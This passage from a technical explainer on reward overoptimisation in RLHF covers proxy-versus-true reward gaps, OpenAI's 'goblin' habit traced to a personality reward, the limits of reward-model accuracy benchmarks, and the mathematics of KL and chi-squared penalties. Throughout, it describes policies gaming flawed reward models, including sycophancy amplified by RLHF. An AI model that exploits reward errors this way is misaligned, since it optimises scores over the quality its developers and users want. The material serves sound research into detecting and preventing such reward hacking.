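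Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such outcomes. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference policy. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same, so every score computed on those answers is identical. After optimisation, the correction works cleanly in one case. In another, true reward rises but the policy also shifts towards a different unwanted feature. In the other two, true reward doesn't improve, either because that shift outweighs the benefit or because the correction goes too far. You couldn't distinguish the cases even if you knew the true reward of every test answer. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

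The gap is measured on the current policy's answers, but it adds all the errors together. If a correction removes 0.5 points of error from length and the policy adds 0.4 points from overconfidence, the gap shrinks by only 0.1, and the plot doesn't show that one error has replaced another. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) separately on the optimised policy's answers, alongside true reward, and repeating the test with at least two reference policies. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it.

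### OpenAI's goblins

Some errors in a reward are too small or too specific to show up in either curve. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that reached ChatGPT's users. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced it to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

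In the team's audit, the Nerdy reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of datasets. This looks like causal Goodhart, because a playful writer might mention a goblin, but adding goblins doesn't make an answer more playful in the way OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI says that the habit of using creature words didn't show up as a failed evaluation or a sudden change in a training metric. Averaging the gap over all answers would dilute the habit's effect. If a creature word added half a point of undeserved reward and training put one in an additional 2% of answers, the average gap would grow by 0.01 points. The true reward might not fall at all, since a single mention of a goblin can be charming. Users disliked seeing the same joke repeatedly, and a true reward that scores each answer separately can't measure that, however careful the labellers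 are.

The habit also spread beyond the prompts on which OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the spread, because the fine-tuning data included answers from earlier models. Plotting true and proxy reward on only the Nerdy prompts would not have shown this spread. OpenAI hasn't published its reward curves, so outsiders can't check whether a gap was visible.

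OpenAI found the cause by comparing answers with and without the creature words and checking which reward signals gave higher scores to the answers with them. It later removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause and also had the habit.

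## Does the gap measure reward model quality better than accuracy does?

Measuring the gap requires a source of true reward and either an optimised policy or a large pool of sampled answers. Measuring accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, takes much less work. Developers set aside some of the human comparisons before training, then measure how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

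Public benchmarks mostly work the same way. For example, *RewardBench* (2024) consists of pairs of answers in which one is better for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a factual error in the other.

### Rare errors and the damage they do

An accuracy test gives every pair of answers the same weight, so it can miss errors on rare answers that optimisation later makes common.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 times. This kind of answer has a true reward of −5, but the reward model scores it +5. The reward model scores all other answers correctly, and the best of them have a true reward of 3. Only about 2 in 10,000 random pairs contain a bad answer, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 99.98%. A policy that maximises the proxy reward alone will still give the bad answer every time. Its true reward is −5 when it could have been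 3, and theorists call this 8-point shortfall its regret.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result that low training error does not guarantee low regret. The example shows the idea behind such a proof. However low the limit on error, a bad answer can be rare enough that overrating it keeps the error below the limit. The regret doesn't shrink as the answer gets rarer, because the optimised policy gives that answer every time.

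A small average error does limit the damage if every answer is common enough. If the average error is 0.001 points and every answer has a probability of at least 1 in 100, the error on any single answer is at most 0.1 points. But a 100-token answer whose tokens each had a 50% chance has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so this guarantee is useless for language models. The result describes a worst case, though, and doesn't show how often accurate reward models fail in practice.

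### When accuracy would be enough

If independent noise were the only error, accuracy would determine the gap completely. Let the true reward and the noise be normally distributed with variances V and N. A fraction V / (V + N) of any proxy gain is then real, and the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly is

accuracy = 1 − arctan(√(N/V)) / π

With 90% accuracy, about 90% of the proxy gain is real. With 75% accuracy it is half, and with 60% accuracy only about a tenth. (These figures assume that the test labels are themselves right. Labelling mistakes lower the measured accuracy further.)

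In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) derived the same relationship as an integral and compared it with experiments. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold model in turn, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with identical settings, and calculated the first policy's gain as a share of the second's.

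Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, so it accounted for about 57% and 41% of the variation. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The gold reward hardly fell as KL increased when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's labels were flipped. Independent normal noise can't cause such a fall, so some other kind of error must have contributed.

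The best answers for testing the reward model also depended on the optimiser. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative on pairs of one answer with middling gold reward and one with low gold reward. For PPO, pairs of a very good answer and a middling one worked better. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO optimising harder, so that the reward model spends more of the run comparing good answers with each other.

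### Turning two curves into one number

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, start from the finding that benchmark scores correlate only weakly with the results of optimised policies. They propose a measure taken from the two-curve plot instead. They fit the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues to both curves and define the degree of overoptimisation as

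γ = area between the two curves / area under the true curve

Both areas run from the reference policy to the largest KL in the experiment. With n = 1,024 this is 5.93 nats, so d, the square root of KL, goes from 0 to 2.44. Suppose the true reward is d(1 − 0.2d) and the proxy reward is d(1 − 0.05d). The curves are then 0.15d² apart, and the area between them is 0.72. The area under the true curve is 2.00, so γ is about 0.36, compared with zero if the curves coincided.

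It isn't quite clear which curves Kim and colleagues used. Their definition of γ refers to the curves of the gold and proxy reward models, which suggests the usual plot, but according to the appendix, the fits use the true rewards of the answers that each reward model selects. The published values fit the appendix's description better. With correctness as the true reward, they range from 0.35 to 1.02, and a reward model whose selections were no better than random answers would get exactly 1. If the proxy curve showed the proxy's own score instead, a weak reward model could get a γ far above 1, because its true gain, which is in the denominator, would be close to zero.

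On the second reading, γ measures the true reward lost by selecting with the proxy instead of with the true reward. A γ of 0.6 means that the proxy captured about 40% of the available gain, averaged over the curve. This is close to what Wen and colleagues measured. It differs from the proxy-true gap because the proxy's own scores no longer appear in it. In the example, the higher of the two curves would now go in the denominator, and γ would be 0.27.

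### What the measure predicts

Kim and colleagues tested 14 public reward models on 500 competition mathematics problems. Nine score whole answers, and five score each step of a solution. Two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote 1,024 answers to every problem. The true reward was either correctness or the score from a gold model, which was the reward model that had done best at selecting among 64 answers. Correctness avoids the errors that a gold model might share with the proxies.

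The team then compared γ with the accuracy of policies optimised against the same reward models. For best-of-64 on the same 500 problems, the published scores for the 7-billion-parameter policy give an r² (the share of variation a straight line explains) of 0.99. That agreement is almost guaranteed, because both numbers depend on how often the reward model selects a correct answer to these problems. Two other comparisons are more informative. One is best-of-64 on 390 new problems from Chinese college entrance exams, and the other is PPO, for which the paper reports an r² above 0.7.

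Since measuring γ takes a lot of compute, the team looked for a test that needs less and still correlates with it. They tried 16 designs, which differed in where the right and wrong answers came from, how many there were, and how the score was calculated. With the 7-billion-parameter policy and correctness as the true reward, the r² between test score and γ ranged from 0.03 to 0.94 across designs. The table compares three of the designs with γ itself. The last two columns are calculated from the scores the paper lists for each reward model, 14 for best-of-n and ten for PPO.

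| Measure | r² with γ | r² with best-of-64 accuracy on new problems | r² with PPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| *RewardBench* mathematics pairs | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Three right and three wrong answers, strict scoring | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Three right and three wrong answers, average over pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Under strict scoring, a reward model passes a problem only if it scores every right answer above every wrong one. The average instead uses the share of the nine right-wrong pairs that the model orders correctly.

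The pairs in the second row fail as a test because a reward model can do well on them by preferring short answers. The right answers are human-written solutions that skip steps and average 219 tokens. The wrong ones come from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, which tends to be wordier. A 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant scored 95.1% on this test, but 20.2% after the team had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step.

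Wrong answers from several language models worked better than wrong answers from one, and several answers per problem worked better than a single pair. Rewriting one answer in different styles helped much less, because the variants were too alike. In a smaller programming test with nine reward models, a benchmark based on these findings again predicted best-of-16 results better than existing benchmarks did. The evidence was weaker for safety prompts, where the r² was not significant, although the rankings had a correlation above 0.6.

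Strict scoring tracked γ most closely, with an r² of 0.94, but its r² with PPO results was 0.74, lower than the 0.83 for the average over pairs. Kim and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark just to match γ. They suggest that strict scoring suits best-of-n, where only the top answer matters, while PPO needs a stable learning signal more than a perfect ranking.

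This warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. With ten reward models, an r² of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The accuracies after PPO also ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%, and a result on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points.

The last row of the table matters most for choosing between accuracy and the gap. The average over pairs is ordinary accuracy measured on more varied answers, and it predicted PPO results about as well as γ did. Much of accuracy's bad reputation therefore seems to come from poorly chosen test answers. For best-of-n on new problems, γ predicted results better than the average over pairs did, but strict scoring of the same six answers predicted them at least as well as γ.

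### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Even on well-chosen answers, accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in the right order is as accurate as one that scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. The two are equally good for best-of-n, but the first provides very little signal for PPO and similar methods, which adjust the policy in proportion to differences in score.

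Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the proxy reward and to the true reward. (Multiplying all scores by ten would also raise the variance, so the team put every reward model on a common scale before comparing them.)

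In their main experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and the policy had 2.8 billion parameters. The team trained five proxies, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy's own answers rather than from other models. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the differences between the true reward's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
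|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Over six passes through the training prompts, the compressed true reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies. For about the first two passes, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the uncompressed true reward (variance 0.256). With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell, so which reward is better to train on depends on when training stops.

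Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass of training, while accuracy on other models' answers had a correlation of −0.51. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with success, and that their set included a perfectly accurate model designed to make true reward rise slowly. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

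A small proxy-true gap would not reveal this problem. The compressed reward doesn't overrate any answers that the policy could exploit, so overoptimisation is unlikely. The weakness shows up as lower true reward after a given amount of training.

Razin and colleagues also found that accuracy on the policy's own answers mattered. Training worked poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation when the reward model did well on other models' answers but badly on the policy's. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from sampling the test answers from the model they were going to optimise. They trained all their reward models on versions of one dataset, whereas Razin and colleagues deliberately varied where the training answers came from, so their reward models differed more in ways that a test on the policy's own answers could detect.

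### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim, in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used separate reward models to score relevance, factuality and completeness, and saved versions of each at different points in its training. The accuracy of these versions ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three qualities and all three T5 sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

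Chen and colleagues think that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting. In the relevance task, the most successful reward model gave higher and more variable scores than the most accurate one, which would also fit Razin and colleagues' account. But in the factuality task, the most successful model's scores varied less than the most accurate one's, so reward variance doesn't fully explain the results.

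The study's measure of success is weak. Three other reward models scored the finished policies, with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. These models were hardly more accurate than the best proxies, and the study had no human ratings of the policies. Picking the best result from many runs also makes the paradox more likely to appear. Even if accuracy made no difference, the highest score would usually come from a moderately accurate version, because there are many of those and only one most accurate version. The study shows that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy, which the theory of reward variance also implies, but it doesn't show that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

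### Evidence that a held-out test can work

Gao and colleagues had hypothesised nearly the opposite, that two reward models with the same validation loss (the average loss on held-out comparisons) would be equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached it through more parameters or more data. They compared validation loss with the gold reward at best-of-1,000 for many combinations of model size and data, and called the result "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

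Validation loss contains more information than accuracy because it also depends on how far apart the scores are. But the more important difference between the studies is probably the set of reward models. Gao and colleagues' proxies all started from GPT-3 models and learned from the same gold model's labels on answers from the same policy. Such reward models are likely to make similar mistakes, so one number can rank them. Kim and colleagues' 14 reward models came from different developers and had different training data and biases, so a test that happens to favor one bias can distort the ranking.

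In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, even reward models that differed only in their random seeds disagreed about the answers that optimisation selected, although their accuracy was almost the same. Validation loss can help a developer compare several sizes of one reward model, but it would be much less useful for comparing that model with one from another company.

### What newer benchmarks do differently

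*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the 2024 benchmark, reflects several of these lessons. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The answers come from 20 language models and some human writers. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

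Five of its six domains use plain accuracy. They cover factual errors, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The best reward model in the published ranking averaged 84.1% over all six domains but scored only 66.3% on exact instructions.

The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To score well, a reward model must rank every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model scores "red" at 4, "green" at 1 and a wrong answer at 0. Plain accuracy would count this as correct because the order is right, but the policy gains more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by switching from the wrong answer to "green".

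Malik and colleagues report that scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-n results, and describe the scores as a helpful signal for PPO. They also found that PPO can do significantly worse when the reward model and the policy were trained from different base models, so they warn against simply choosing the highest-scoring reward model.

An average score can also hide a serious weakness in a reward model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which look for a reward model's shortcomings, predict the results of training better than average scores do. This makes sense because a policy can exploit one kind of answer that the reward model badly overrates, even if it scores the rest well.

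### What the gap adds and what it costs

A two-curve plot shows how the reward model behaves as optimisation pushes the policy further from its starting point, which no benchmark score shows. Two reward models might both get 80% on a benchmark, while the true reward peaks at 5 nats with one and is still rising at 20 nats with the other. Developers need that information to decide how long to train.

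Measuring the gap takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues say that computing γ takes more than 500,000 inferences per reward model, because the model must score 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. Their benchmark with six answers per problem needs at most 3,000 inferences. Every reward model can score the same sampled answers, but each new policy needs a new set. A PPO curve requires at least one separate training run for each reward model.

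*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that judging a reward model by the policy it produces is difficult because the result depends on the algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of computing power and other settings. Nobody knows which of these matter most. If human approval is used for both training and evaluation, the two will also tend to fail together.

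Kim and colleagues' experiments contain examples of this dependence. With one policy, a step-scoring reward model from Skywork had a lower γ than one from Qwen (0.42 against 0.46), but with the other policy it had a higher γ (0.44 against 0.35). The optimiser can change the order too. With the first policy, the reward model Eurus did worse than ArmoRM in best-of-64 (35.6% against 37.8%) but better after PPO (29.2% against 27.2%). Differences this small could be noise.

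Razin and colleagues found the same dependence in a direct test. They trained several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families against four public reward models, and which one raised the true reward most depended on the policy. Their proof explains how this can happen. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes gives the answer favored by the first reward model can learn quickly from that model, but a policy that almost never gives that answer learns almost nothing from it, because nearly all its samples get the same low score.

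A two-curve plot therefore measures a reward model together with a policy and an optimiser, over a certain range of KL. A developer with many candidate reward models can reasonably narrow them down by their accuracy on varied answers. Plotting both curves takes more compute, but it is worth doing for the few that remain, with the policy and training method the developer plans to use.

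## What should beta do to the two curves in theory?

Developers control how far a policy moves from the reference policy mainly through beta, the weight on the KL penalty. If an optimiser solves the penalised objective exactly, one can calculate how beta affects both rewards. The calculation describes only where training ends up at a given beta, not the path it takes to get there.

### The best policy for each beta

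Take a single prompt, and write r(y) for the proxy reward of answer y and π₀(y) for its probability under the reference policy. The policy that maximises the average proxy reward minus beta times KL is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = beta × log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + beta × log Z. Substituting this into the objective shows that any policy π achieves

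beta × log Z − beta × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

The formula multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(difference in score/beta). In the earlier example, two equally likely answers have scores that differ by 1 point. A beta of 0.5 makes the higher-scoring answer e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other, which gives it 88% of their combined probability. A beta of 0.05 makes it about 485 million times as probable.

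Doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta, so a value of beta means little without the scale of the rewards. A developer who switches to a new reward model but keeps the old beta may optimise much harder than before, or hardly at all.

PPO approximates this policy if it runs close to convergence and the model is flexible enough, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Many real runs stop before they get that close.

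### How fast the two rewards change

As beta shrinks, 1/beta grows, and each answer's probability changes at the rate

π*(y) × (r(y) − average proxy reward)

Answers that score above the policy's current average become more common and the rest become rarer. The average of any quantity therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward, taken over the current policy's answers. Applied to the two rewards, this gives

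rate of change of proxy reward = variance of proxy reward

rate of change of true reward = covariance of true reward and proxy reward

Because a variance can't be negative, the proxy reward never falls as beta shrinks, however bad the reward model is. The true reward rises only while the policy's higher-scoring answers also tend to be better. It peaks where the covariance between the proxy and true rewards reaches zero.

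Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the reference policy gives with probabilities 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the reward model scores the first two correctly and overrates the third by 3 points.

| Beta | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward | Variance of proxy | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
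| 2 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| 0.25 | 2.64 | 1.62 | −0.29 | 0.26 | −0.46 |

As beta falls, the policy at first shifts mostly from the first answer to the second, which raises the true reward. The third answer's share is 5% at a beta of 1, 16% at 0.5 and 64% at 0.25. The true reward peaks at about 0.51, where beta is near 0.63 and the KL is 0.41 nats. Someone who tried only betas of 1 and 0.5 would see almost the same true reward at both and could easily miss that 0.5 is past the peak.

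KL grows at a rate of variance/beta as 1/beta increases, which gives the slopes of the curves in a plot against KL. Each additional nat adds beta points of proxy reward and changes the true reward by beta × covariance/variance. The ratio of covariance to variance is the true reward gained per point of proxy reward. In the example, it falls from 0.79 at the reference policy to 0.41 at a beta of 1 and −0.39 at a beta of 0.5.

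A developer can estimate this ratio without training another policy by scoring several of the current policy's answers to each prompt with both measures. A ratio near zero suggests that a smaller beta won't help. If the reward model's only error is independent, normally distributed noise, the ratio is the same at every beta, so the true reward curve has no peak.

The normal distribution also makes the effect of beta on KL easy to calculate. If proxy rewards have a standard deviation of σ under the reference policy, their variance stays at σ² for every beta. The gain in proxy reward is then σ²/beta and the KL is σ²/(2 × beta²). The gain therefore equals σ × √(2 × KL), the upper limit that Aouad and colleagues proved. Halving beta quadruples KL, which is not far from the fivefold increase in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation policies.

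### Forecasting from the reference policy's answers

Shapira and colleagues give a formula for how the average of any bounded measure of an answer changes between the reference policy and the optimal policy at any beta. The change equals the measure's covariance with exp(r(y)/beta) over the reference policy's answers, divided by Z. They use the formula to explain why RLHF can make a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r(y)/beta) than answers that correct the user. Best-of-n follows the same pattern, with a power of each answer's rank in place of the exponential.

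When beta is large, the direction of the change depends on which group of answers has the higher average reward. As beta shrinks, the direction depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few rare ones can reverse it. In the example, the third answer reverses the direction for the true reward.

In principle, then, a developer could forecast the true reward at every beta from one batch of reference answers. The forecast is least reliable where it matters most, because the batch may miss rare answers. A sample of 100 would miss the third answer 37% of the time, and the forecast would then wrongly show true reward rising to 1.

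Shapira and colleagues also note that the shift almost disappears if the reference policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer. This holds only if the rare answers' scores aren't too high relative to beta. The third answer, for example, became the most likely one even though it started at 1%.

### Why the best beta depends on the reward model

If the third answer has a proxy reward of 0 instead of 2, it's still overrated by a point, but it no longer outscores the good answer. The true reward is 0.53 at a beta of 1, 0.76 at 0.5 and 0.96 at 0.25, and it keeps rising toward 1 as beta shrinks, with no peak. A beta of 0.25 is therefore a good choice with this reward model, though it was disastrous with the first.

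Partly improving the reward model moves the peak. If the third answer's proxy score is 1.5, the true reward peaks at 0.68 with beta near 0.37. The peak disappears once the third answer's proxy score is no higher than the second's. If the scores stay at their original values but the third answer is 100 times rarer, the best beta falls to about 0.25 and the peak rises to 0.93.

There is therefore no particular reason to expect a beta copied from another project to be right, even after rescaling the rewards. This is consistent with Aouad and colleagues' finding that the KL budget should grow with the amount of preference data, since more comparisons generally leave fewer reward model errors for the policy to exploit.

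Tuning beta also can't make up for a poor reward model. In the original example, the proxy-trained policy's true reward peaks at 0.51, at a KL of 0.41 nats. A policy optimised for the true reward would reach 0.74 at the same KL. The same beta also applies to every prompt. The average true reward peaks where the average covariance is zero, and by then the true reward is usually already falling on some prompts and still rising on others.

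*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how an error like the third answer's can come from having very little data. Its example also has three answers, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third answer. If it does, the training loss keeps falling as the reward model scores the third answer further above the first, so fully minimising the loss would make the gap between their scores infinite.

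If the third answer's lead is infinite, every beta produces a policy that always gives that answer. In practice, developers stop training long before the lead becomes infinite, but it is still unjustified. Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the labels with the reward model's predictions during training, which reduces the influence of pairs that labellers rarely compared.

### When no beta helps

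*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail even without infinite scores if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of an answer scoring above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, that chance multiplied by e^(tx) goes to infinity for every positive t.

Their construction starts from the reference policy and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t, for some constant c, and scale down all other answers to make room. These answers contribute at least t × c/t, or c, to the average, so the proxy reward rises by about c or more. The KL cost is roughly

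(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(score above t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed for a given gain goes to zero as the threshold t rises. The table shows the KL divergence needed to gain at least 10 points (c = 10) for two distributions. The chance of a score above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
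|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy 99.9% of the time. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a small KL can move the average of a light-tailed reward only slightly. So if the true reward is light-tailed, its average must stay close to the reference policy's, and almost all of the large proxy gain is error.

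The constant c can be arbitrarily large, so the penalised objective has no maximum at any beta. Z is infinite, so the formula for the best policy no longer applies. Raising beta doesn't help, because beta multiplies a KL that is already close to zero.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalised run would more likely let both proxy reward and KL grow, which could still produce real gains. They are more worried about runs that hold KL at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy trained this way can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good. Training also can't reinforce an answer until the policy has sampled it, and answers that the reference policy gives once in a trillion samples may never come up.

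Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as beta goes to zero if the error is independent of the true reward, both are light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

Independence is essential here, and an error that averages zero at every level of quality is not enough. In their counterexample, true reward follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a random error with a variance of 4, and all others are scored exactly. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a lucky error, so selecting for ever higher scores never gets the average true reward much above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the least luck.)

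The three-answer example violates independence in a simpler way, because all of the error falls on the worst answer. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though the reward models Kwa's team tested appeared to be light-tailed.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the OpenAssistant model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, which are closer to what a policy would produce, Starling's scores also looked roughly normal.

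Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would almost never write it (its log-probability was about −1,340). A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average proxy reward would rise by only 0.026 points. With the same KL divergence, a policy could always give an answer that scores in the top 1 in 600,000 of the chat model's answers.

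This is decent evidence against a catastrophic failure in these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. A model with a limited context has finitely many possible answers, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but in practice they could still get large enough to behave that way. Rewards that don't come from a reward model could be worse. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would restore the guarantee against runaway scores, but the agent would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

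### Penalising the probability ratio itself

KL is a weak defence against rare, overrated answers because it depends on the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1

where E averages over the answers that π gives. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, the answers above the threshold have become a billion times as probable. They make up 0.1% of the policy's answers, so χ² is about a million, while KL is 0.02 nats.

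Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to put a lower limit on the true reward. They assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the reference policy's answers, and that the new policy gives only answers that the reference policy could also give. Measuring each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy, they prove that

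true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

This follows from splitting the proxy reward into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ², and no policy can raise the remainder's average by more than √χ² times its standard deviation. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

The limit suggests maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ × √(1 − ρ²) × √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.81 and σ × √(1 − ρ²) is 0.29. The best policy under this objective never gives the first answer, gives the second 91% of the time and the third 9%, and has a true reward of 0.83. With the KL penalty, no beta gives a true reward above 0.51.

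The difference comes from how each penalty relates an answer's score to its boost, the factor that multiplies its probability under the reference model. Under KL, the boost grows exponentially with the score, so at a beta of 0.25 the third answer's boost is 55 times the second's. Under chi-squared, the boost is zero below some threshold and grows linearly above it, and the third answer's boost is only 2.8 times the second's.

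The example makes the chi-squared penalty look better than it is, because the reward model's one serious error is on a rare answer. If the third answer had made up 30% of the reference policy's answers, replacing some of the first, the correlation would have been negative and the theorem wouldn't have applied. Setting the weight also requires an estimate of ρ, and therefore some true rewards for the reference policy's answers. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees that the true reward has risen only if the right-hand side is positive, so the true reward may have fallen if that side is negative.

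Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared and KL penalties in RLHF, using a large reward model as the true reward, tuning the weight of each penalty and running five seeds. The median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared, 16.81 with KL, 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. True reward was therefore far higher with either penalty than with none, but chi-squared beat KL by only 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

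Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the best policy to treat beta × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward. Their method, χPO, replaces the log of this ratio with the ratio plus its log, which amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If true rewards range from 0 to R, the ratio for the best policy is then at most about 1 + R/beta, whereas under KL alone it can reach e^(R/beta). With R = 1 and a beta of 0.05, these limits are roughly 21 and 485 million.

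Huang and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons and a suitable beta, χPO falls short of any chosen policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the chosen policy's average probability ratio to the reference policy. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. With DPO, the number of comparisons needed can depend instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. They also construct a case in which every beta makes DPO either overoptimise or stay too close to the reference policy, but some beta works for χPO.

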